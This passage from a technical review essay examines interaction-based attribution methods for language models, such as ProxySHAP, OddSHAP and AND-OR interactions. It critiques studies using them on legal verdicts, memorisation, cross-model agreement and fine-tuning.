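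ProxySHAP can also correct the trees' errors. It estimates the interactions in the difference between the model's scores and the trees' predictions, then adds them to the result. But this estimate is noisy, and its variance can grow as n^{k−1} for interactions of order k. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 variables. For triples in a 100-word prompt, it would need far more than 10,000 runs.

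In the reported tests on 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. Measuring these errors required exact interaction values. Running every masked state could provide those values only for inputs with up to 25 variables, so the tests on larger inputs used models with special structure, such as decision trees. The results therefore don't show how accurate ProxySHAP would be on a 500-word prompt to a language model.

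Modeling interactions can also improve the scores given to single words. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses ProxySPEX to choose important Fourier terms of odd order, because only odd-order terms affect Shapley values. Its method, OddSHAP, runs the model on each mask and its opposite, which swaps the kept and masked words. Subtracting one of the model's scores from the other cancels every even-order term. OddSHAP had the best average rank across eight datasets.

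On the one language example, a DistilBERT input with 14 variables, OddSHAP was less accurate than RegressionMSR, which corrects the errors of boosted trees. With 1,440 runs, OddSHAP's mean squared error was 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ and RegressionMSR's was 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. The trees alone had an error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. On a table of crime data with 101 variables, OddSHAP had the lowest error, 0.13, and the next best method had an error of 0.56.

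*PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression behind KernelSHAP and reports that adding any number of them improves the estimates. Fumagalli and colleagues found mixed results when they compared PolySHAP, using sets of up to three variables, with LeverageSHAP, an improved KernelSHAP without interactions. PolySHAP's error was about a thousand times lower on property data but slightly higher on the DistilBERT example, at 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 7.7 × 10⁻⁵. The compute needed for the regression also grows with the square of the number of terms, and their table has no PolySHAP results for inputs with more than 30 variables.

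None of these methods extends the AND-OR search to long prompts. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* suggests scaling up with SPEX, ProxySPEX or a sparse version of the AND transform. But Kang and colleagues found the sparse AND transform too sensitive to noise, and the other two return Fourier terms. Someone who wants AND-OR interactions for a 100-word prompt must still choose about ten words to vary, group the words into larger units, or accept a conversion that uses only AND or only OR.

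## What have interactions shown about language models?

Quanshi Zhang's group has mostly accepted the limit of about ten variables and used AND-OR interactions to study what a confidence score alone can't show, such as whether a model reaches a correct verdict for acceptable reasons and how further training changes the makeup of that score. The group repeatedly claims that interactions among few words are more reliable than interactions among many.

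### Legal judgments

In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Two were general models (Qwen2.5-14B and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1), and two were legal models (SaulLM-7B for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese). They used 100 cases per task, drawn from two English and three Chinese datasets. The study is the published version of *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*.

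Two senior legal experts chose ten phrases from each case. A group of 16 experts and volunteers then put each phrase into one of three categories:

- Relevant phrases give the direct reason for the verdict.
- Irrelevant phrases describe things like the time of day or the defendant's mood.
- Forbidden phrases are misleading, such as those describing what another defendant did.

Chen and colleagues count an AND interaction as reliable if it includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. Otherwise, they count its whole effect as unreliable. They divide an OR interaction's effect equally among its phrases and count only the relevant phrases' shares as reliable. For example, if an interaction between two relevant phrases and one forbidden phrase has an effect of 0.6, then 0.4 of it is reliable if it is an OR interaction, and none of it is if it is an AND interaction.

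The reliable share is the total absolute size of the reliable effects divided by that of all salient effects. Chen and colleagues report that over half of the interactions in both the legal and the general models represented unreasonable or incorrect justifications, even when the verdict appeared correct.

In the case described most fully, Andy and Bob deceived Charlie one morning, and the three had an argument. Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, injuring him slightly. Bob hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. For Andy, SaulLM gave the verdict "Assault" and BAI-Law gave "Intentional Injury". Both verdicts were correct under the laws of the countries concerned.

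The relevant phrases were "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured". "Morning" and "had an argument" were irrelevant, and Bob's four phrases ("hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death") were forbidden. Some of the main effects were:

| Interaction | Label | SaulLM | BAI-Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| slightly injured | relevant | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| bit | relevant | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| bit OR slightly injured | relevant | 0.10 | 0.06 |
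| death | forbidden | −1.04 | −0.43 |

In SaulLM, "with a shovel" added 0.93 and "injuring" added 0.19. The reliable share was 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law. Chen and colleagues conclude that SaulLM tends to memorise sensitive words, such as names of weapons, rather than identify who did what.

The effect of "death" can be explained without assuming that SaulLM bases Andy's verdict on Bob's actions. A single phrase's AND effect is measured with the other nine phrases masked. The masked prompt still says Bob caused the death, but it no longer says what Andy did to Charlie, so a more serious charge than assault would be a reasonable guess for Andy too. To test whether Bob's actions affect Andy's verdict, we could leave Andy's part of the case intact, change only what Bob did, and check whether the score for Andy's verdict changes.

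The reliable share also does not account for effects that cancel out. The three forbidden effects in SaulLM have a total absolute size of 2.16 but add up to 0.08, while the three relevant effects in the table add up to 0.90. A model can therefore have a low reliable share even though its unreliable effects barely change the final score. Those effects could still matter in a slightly different case where they no longer cancel.

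### How much depends on the labels?

The labels in this case are debatable. Many legal systems can hold people who commit a crime together responsible for each other's actions, so whether Bob's blow is "forbidden" evidence against Andy depends on the law and on what the two had agreed. In another example, Andy stabs Bob to death "during a conflict", and Chen and colleagues label that phrase irrelevant to a verdict of murder. But in some jurisdictions provocation can reduce murder to a lesser offence, so the phrase could be relevant.

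They tried to avoid such disputes by having experts select simple, uncontroversial cases. That makes the labels easier to defend but the results less representative of real courts.

Changing one label can change the result considerably. For the six SaulLM effects given above, 29% of their total size is reliable. Relabeling only "death" as relevant raises that share to 63%. Reporting how often the annotators disagreed, and how much the reliable share changed when they disagreed, would show how serious this problem is.

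The share also needs a baseline, because it depends on how many phrases have each label. Suppose a model's AND effects were equally strong for every set of a given size, whatever the labels. Its reliable share would then be:

| Phrases in the interaction | 4 relevant, 2 irrelevant, 4 forbidden | 4 relevant, 6 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 67% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% |

For OR effects, it would be 40% throughout. The first set of labels matches the axe-and-shovel case, so 41.5% and 44.5% are only slightly better than a model that ignores the labels would get. This supports Chen and colleagues' concern about that case.

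The second set matches a case in which Andy punches Bob into a coma during a fight. The irrelevant phrases include "anger" and "dissatisfaction", and there are no forbidden ones. The reliable share was much higher for this set, at 76.9% for SaulLM and 77.0% for BAI-Law, but a model that ignored the labels could also score that high if many of its interactions involved two or three phrases.

The reliable share also depends on the choice between AND and OR effects, even when the model's scores are identical. In the earlier complaint about terrible service and awful food, an AND-only explanation had effects of 2, 2 and −2, while an OR-only explanation had a single effect of 2. If "terrible" is relevant and "awful" is forbidden, the reliable share is 33% for the AND-only explanation and 50% for the OR-only one. If "awful" is irrelevant instead of forbidden, the shares are 67% and 50%.

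Finally, the reliable share leaves out the weak effects. In the punching case, SaulLM's 50 largest effects had an average absolute size of 0.078, and the other 1,998 averaged 0.005, so the 50 largest add up to about 3.9 and the rest to about 10. Most of the small effects may be noise that cancels out, but we can't use the experts' labels to judge them unless we include them in the calculation.

### A verdict that changes with the victim's job

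The most worrying result in the legal study is that SaulLM's verdict changed with the victim's occupation, which can be seen without computing any interactions. In the case it judged, two men with a knife rob Andy on his way home from work. The verdict was "Robbery" when Andy was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but changed to "Not mentioned" when he was a volunteer. Making him a programmer also changed the verdict.

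Anyone could find this by changing one word and reading the output, but interactions can show in more detail where the change comes from. The phrase "a judge" contributed 0.19 to the score for "Robbery" on its own. The AND effect of the occupation combined with "a day's work" and "belongings" fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when the occupation was changed from judge to volunteer.

But Chen and colleagues count that three-phrase effect as reliable, because "belongings" is relevant and the occupation is classed as irrelevant, not forbidden. The reliable share was 81.4% for one occupation and 84.0% for the other. The model therefore scores well on this measure even though changing the victim's job changes its verdict. I would give the changed verdict more weight than the reliable share when judging the model.

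Chen and colleagues suggest using the reliable share to choose or weight training examples, or as part of a reward. However, training on this measure could reward a model for combining an irrelevant occupation with a relevant phrase, as in the robbery case.

They also argue that the models' preference for low-order interactions challenges the idea that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning. But an interaction's order is the number of phrases that affect the score together, not the number of steps needed to combine them. A question about two numbers could take many steps of arithmetic and still have only one important pair. A model can also reason in text before giving a verdict, and an analysis of the verdict's score alone doesn't cover that text.

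### Memorisation and in-context reasoning

In 2024, Lou and colleagues tried to separate what a model recalls from what it infers from the prompt. They divided the prompt into a premise, such as "Caren works at school as a teacher", and a question, such as "Emily is the colleague of Caren, Emily works as a". They extracted interactions from the question alone, then with the premise included.

Interaction effects found with the question alone count as "foundational memorisation". If adding the premise changes an effect, the change is divided into in-context reasoning and "chaotic memorisation". Chaotic memorisation is the part that varies with logically irrelevant text, such as "John likes singing" added to a question about John's family. In-context reasoning can enhance, eliminate or reverse an existing effect.

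For example, suppose a pair of words has an effect of 0.5 without the premise and 0.8 with it, so the premise adds 0.3. If 0.1 of that comes from changes that should make no logical difference, the remaining 0.2 counts as reasoning.

Lou and colleagues report that reasoning effects cancel almost all the complex memorisation effects and add some relatively simple new ones. They also report many incorrect interactions behind answers that look reasonable.

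A premise can change the score without the model doing any reasoning. "Teacher" already appears in the premise about Caren, so a model could favour it just by repeating an earlier word. The inference is also uncertain, because schools employ cooks and cleaners too. Adding an irrelevant sentence wouldn't rule out repetition, because "teacher" would still be in the input.

A better test would keep the words of the premise but break the connection, for example by making Emily the colleague of someone else. If the supposed reasoning effects stayed the same, they would probably reflect repetition. The group's 2026 studies of law, cross-model agreement and fine-tuning sort interactions by expert labels, by whether another model shares them, or by whether they persist through training, and don't include this test.

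Lou and colleagues acknowledge that memory and reasoning have no clear general boundary, because a model also has to memorise the rules it reasons with. Their categories are more convincing as a description of what changes when we add a premise than as evidence of two separate processes.

### Do different models use the same interactions?

In June 2026, Lou and colleagues compared open models with up to 14 billion parameters from several families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Falcon and GLM. They used 20 sentence beginnings from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, treating ten words in each as variables. They counted an interaction as shared by two models if both had a salient effect for the same set of words, with the same type (AND or OR) and sign.

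The method searches for each model's interactions separately, so it doesn't favor agreement between models as the 2024 joint search did. For each prediction, a pair of models shared 2 to 22 interactions, while 58 to 78 were not shared. The shared ones tended to involve fewer words, and they had larger effects and cancelled each other less.

Lou and colleagues also calculate how much of the score comes from shared interactions:

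κ = |v_shared| / (|v_shared| + |v_non|)

Here v_shared is the sum of the shared effects and v_non is the sum of the others. Lou and colleagues average this ratio over the prompts and over both models in the pair. For pairs of more advanced models, the average ranged from 60.99% to 77.46% on the financial texts. They describe this as more than two thirds of the score, although 60.99% is less than two thirds.

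This measure adds up the effects before taking absolute values, so it hides effects that cancel. If the shared effects add up to 3 and the non-shared ones are 5 and −4, κ is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, even though the non-shared effects make up three quarters of the total absolute size. A high κ means that the shared effects have the larger net sum, but most of a model's interactions can still be specific to that model.

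Some of the overlap could also be due to chance. Ten words have only 110 possible AND and OR interactions of order 1 or 2, but 1,936 of higher order. Suppose two unrelated models each have 80 salient interactions, with 40 drawn at random from each of these two groups. If signs agree half the time, we would expect about 8 shared interactions and 72 non-shared ones. Both numbers fall within the ranges that Lou and colleagues found.

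About 95% of those chance matches would have order 1 or 2, compared with about 45% of the interactions that don't match. So two models could appear to agree on simple patterns just because there are fewer simple patterns. The split between the two groups is invented, and real models may differ, but Lou and colleagues don't compare their results with chance. They could do so by shuffling the ten words in one model's list of interactions and counting the matches again. This would keep the number of interactions at each order but remove any agreement about particular words.

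Chance doesn't easily explain why shared effects are larger, but the cutoff could contribute. An effect far above the cutoff in one model is more likely to exceed it in another than an effect that barely passes.

Lou and colleagues pick a target token that ranks high in both models, which also makes agreement between the models more likely. It would be useful to repeat the comparison on tokens that rank high in only one model.

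BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, two of the weaker models, may have shown lower agreement with other models because they learned to fill gaps in text rather than to predict the next word. Falcon-7B is a fairer comparison with the advanced models because it also predicts the next word, and its agreement with other models was lower too.

### What fine-tuning removes and adds

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model on example prompts and desired answers. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* tracks interactions during this training for seven combinations of model and dataset. Four models from the Qwen and Llama families learned to classify emotions, two Qwen models learned from legal examples, and Gemma-3-4B learned from general instructions. All seven training runs used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices rather than all of the model's weights.

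The study divides the interactions into three groups. Removed interactions are salient before fine-tuning but not at the step being examined. Preserved interactions remain salient at every step up to that point. All other interactions at that step count as newly emerged.

Most removals happened early, for example within the first 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions were mostly high-order, and their positive and negative effects almost completely cancelled. Almost none of them appeared in a second model with a different architecture. The preserved interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases more than half of them, measured by strength, also appeared in the second model. Later in training, many new high-order interactions emerged as the gap between the losses on training and test examples grew.

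The study concludes that fine-tuning briefly removes noise and then mainly causes overfitting, meaning that the model learns details of the training examples that don't help with new ones. But some of this pattern results from the definitions. For example, suppose a pair's effect is just above the cutoff before training, dips below it at step 100 and rises back above it at step 200. The pair then counts as newly emerged, although the original model already had it.

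The preserved group can only shrink, and weak effects are the most likely to drop out of it. High-order effects are also more sensitive to noise in the scores, so we expect them to cross the cutoff more often. Extracting interactions twice from the same version of the model, with different starting values for the search, would show how much of this turnover is due to training. The search itself may cause some of it, since two searches on one unchanged model gave largely different lists in the earlier BERT experiment.

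The study also tries to show that preserved interactions are the "backbone" of the prediction. It converts the sum of each group's effects into a probability and calculates the test loss. Effects that cancel sum to 0, which gives a probability of 50% and a loss of about 0.69, while effects that sum to 3 give a probability of about 95% and a loss of about 0.05.

Groups with strong cancellation will therefore score poorly on this test. The study's other two measures, the share of effects left after cancellation and the average effect per interaction, start from the same sum, so the agreement among the three results is closer to one piece of evidence than three.

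All the models had already been instruction-tuned, as names such as "Instruct" and "Chat" indicate, so they may have had little left to learn from more training of a similar kind. The study didn't test what happens when a base model, trained only to predict text, is fine-tuned for the first time. I am therefore cautious about the study's suggestion that large fine-tuning datasets may add little value.

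The proposal to use interactions to decide when to stop training should be compared with the simpler method of stopping when the loss on held-out examples begins to rise. That method takes one run of the model per example, while a full interaction analysis of ten words takes 1,024. Interactions might give an earlier warning or explain what has gone wrong, but their correlation with the growing gap between training and held-out loss doesn't establish either, because any quantity that rises steadily during training would correlate with that gap.

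### When the wording of a prompt changes

Qin and colleagues use interactions to study prompt sensitivity, or how much a model's behaviour changes when we reword a prompt, in 50 open models from six families. Interactions can change even when the model's confidence in the correct answer stays the same. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a score of 4 under two wordings. Under the first, the score is the sum of two interactions with effects of 2 each, and under the second, the effects are 7 and −3. Removing one interaction would change the score by 2 under the first wording, but by 7 or 3 under the second.

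To interpret such a difference, we need to know how stable the extraction is. The search could return a different mixture of AND and OR effects for two wordings even if the model's scores barely changed. Shapley values would be a useful check because they don't depend on the mixture. If they also changed, we could be more confident that the model was using the words differently.

If rewording a question shifts each masked score slightly and independently, the AND formula amplifies those shifts at high orders, just as it amplifies noise. A larger change at high orders would therefore be weak evidence that the model's reasoning had changed, unless it exceeded what this amplification would produce.

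### Do low-order interactions generalise better?

The most specific figures for this claim come from VGG-16, an image classifier. Zhang and colleagues report in their August 2026 paper that over 70% of the model's order-1 interactions generalised, compared with 32.75% of its order-6 interactions. This difference may not hold for language models.

If an interaction counts as generalising when a second network also has it, we also have to allow for chance matches at each order. With 13 image regions as variables, there are only 13 possible AND interactions of order 1. If the second network had salient effects for ten of them, a randomly chosen one would match 77% of the time, ignoring whether the signs agree.

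There are 1,716 possible sets at order 6. To match 32.75% by chance, the second network would need salient effects for about 560 of them, far more than the average of about 79 that Zhang and colleagues found in even the least sparse network. The lower figure could therefore be the stronger evidence of real agreement. Li and Zhang compared shared interactions with randomly chosen ones in their earlier work on small networks, but the random interactions in such a comparison should have the same mix of orders as the real ones.

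Low-order interactions still have the practical advantage of amplifying noise less, so we can measure them more reliably and should expect them to reappear more often. But a model's real high-order interactions aren't necessarily mistakes. For example, the meaning of a contract clause with five conditions may depend on all five, and a model that responded only to pairs of them would misinterpret it.

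The language-model studies also use "generalise" in a narrow sense. Lou and colleagues and the fine-tuning study compare two models on the same prompt, but they don't test whether an interaction between, say, "never" and "fails" has a similar effect in a hundred different reviews. Lou and colleagues, citing Li and Zhang, wrote in 2024 that networks often reuse a small set of interactions across inputs. We could test this in a language model by putting the same phrase into many sentences and checking whether its effect keeps the same sign and a similar size.

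Agreement between models doesn't make an interaction correct either, because models trained on similar text can share a bad shortcut as easily as a good rule. In the axe-and-shovel case, the legal experts had labelled "death" forbidden, but it had a negative effect in both SaulLM and BAI-Law. It involves only one phrase, so it looks like the kind of simple, shared pattern that Lou and colleagues consider more reliable.

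The studies of law, memorisation, cross-model agreement and fine-tuning all have Quanshi Zhang as an author and use closely related versions of the same search. They also cite earlier work from his group as evidence that low-order interactions are more reliable. Agreement between their results is useful evidence that the pattern is repeatable with this method, but not independent confirmation.

One author of the June 2026 paper also lists an affiliation with SymTrustAI, which markets a diagnostic platform for AI models. This is another reason to want outside tests, though it doesn't invalidate the results. The Berkeley group independently analysed GPT-4o mini's mistake on a trolley problem and found an interaction between four words. That is a single example using a different method, so it can't settle whether low-order interactions generalise better.
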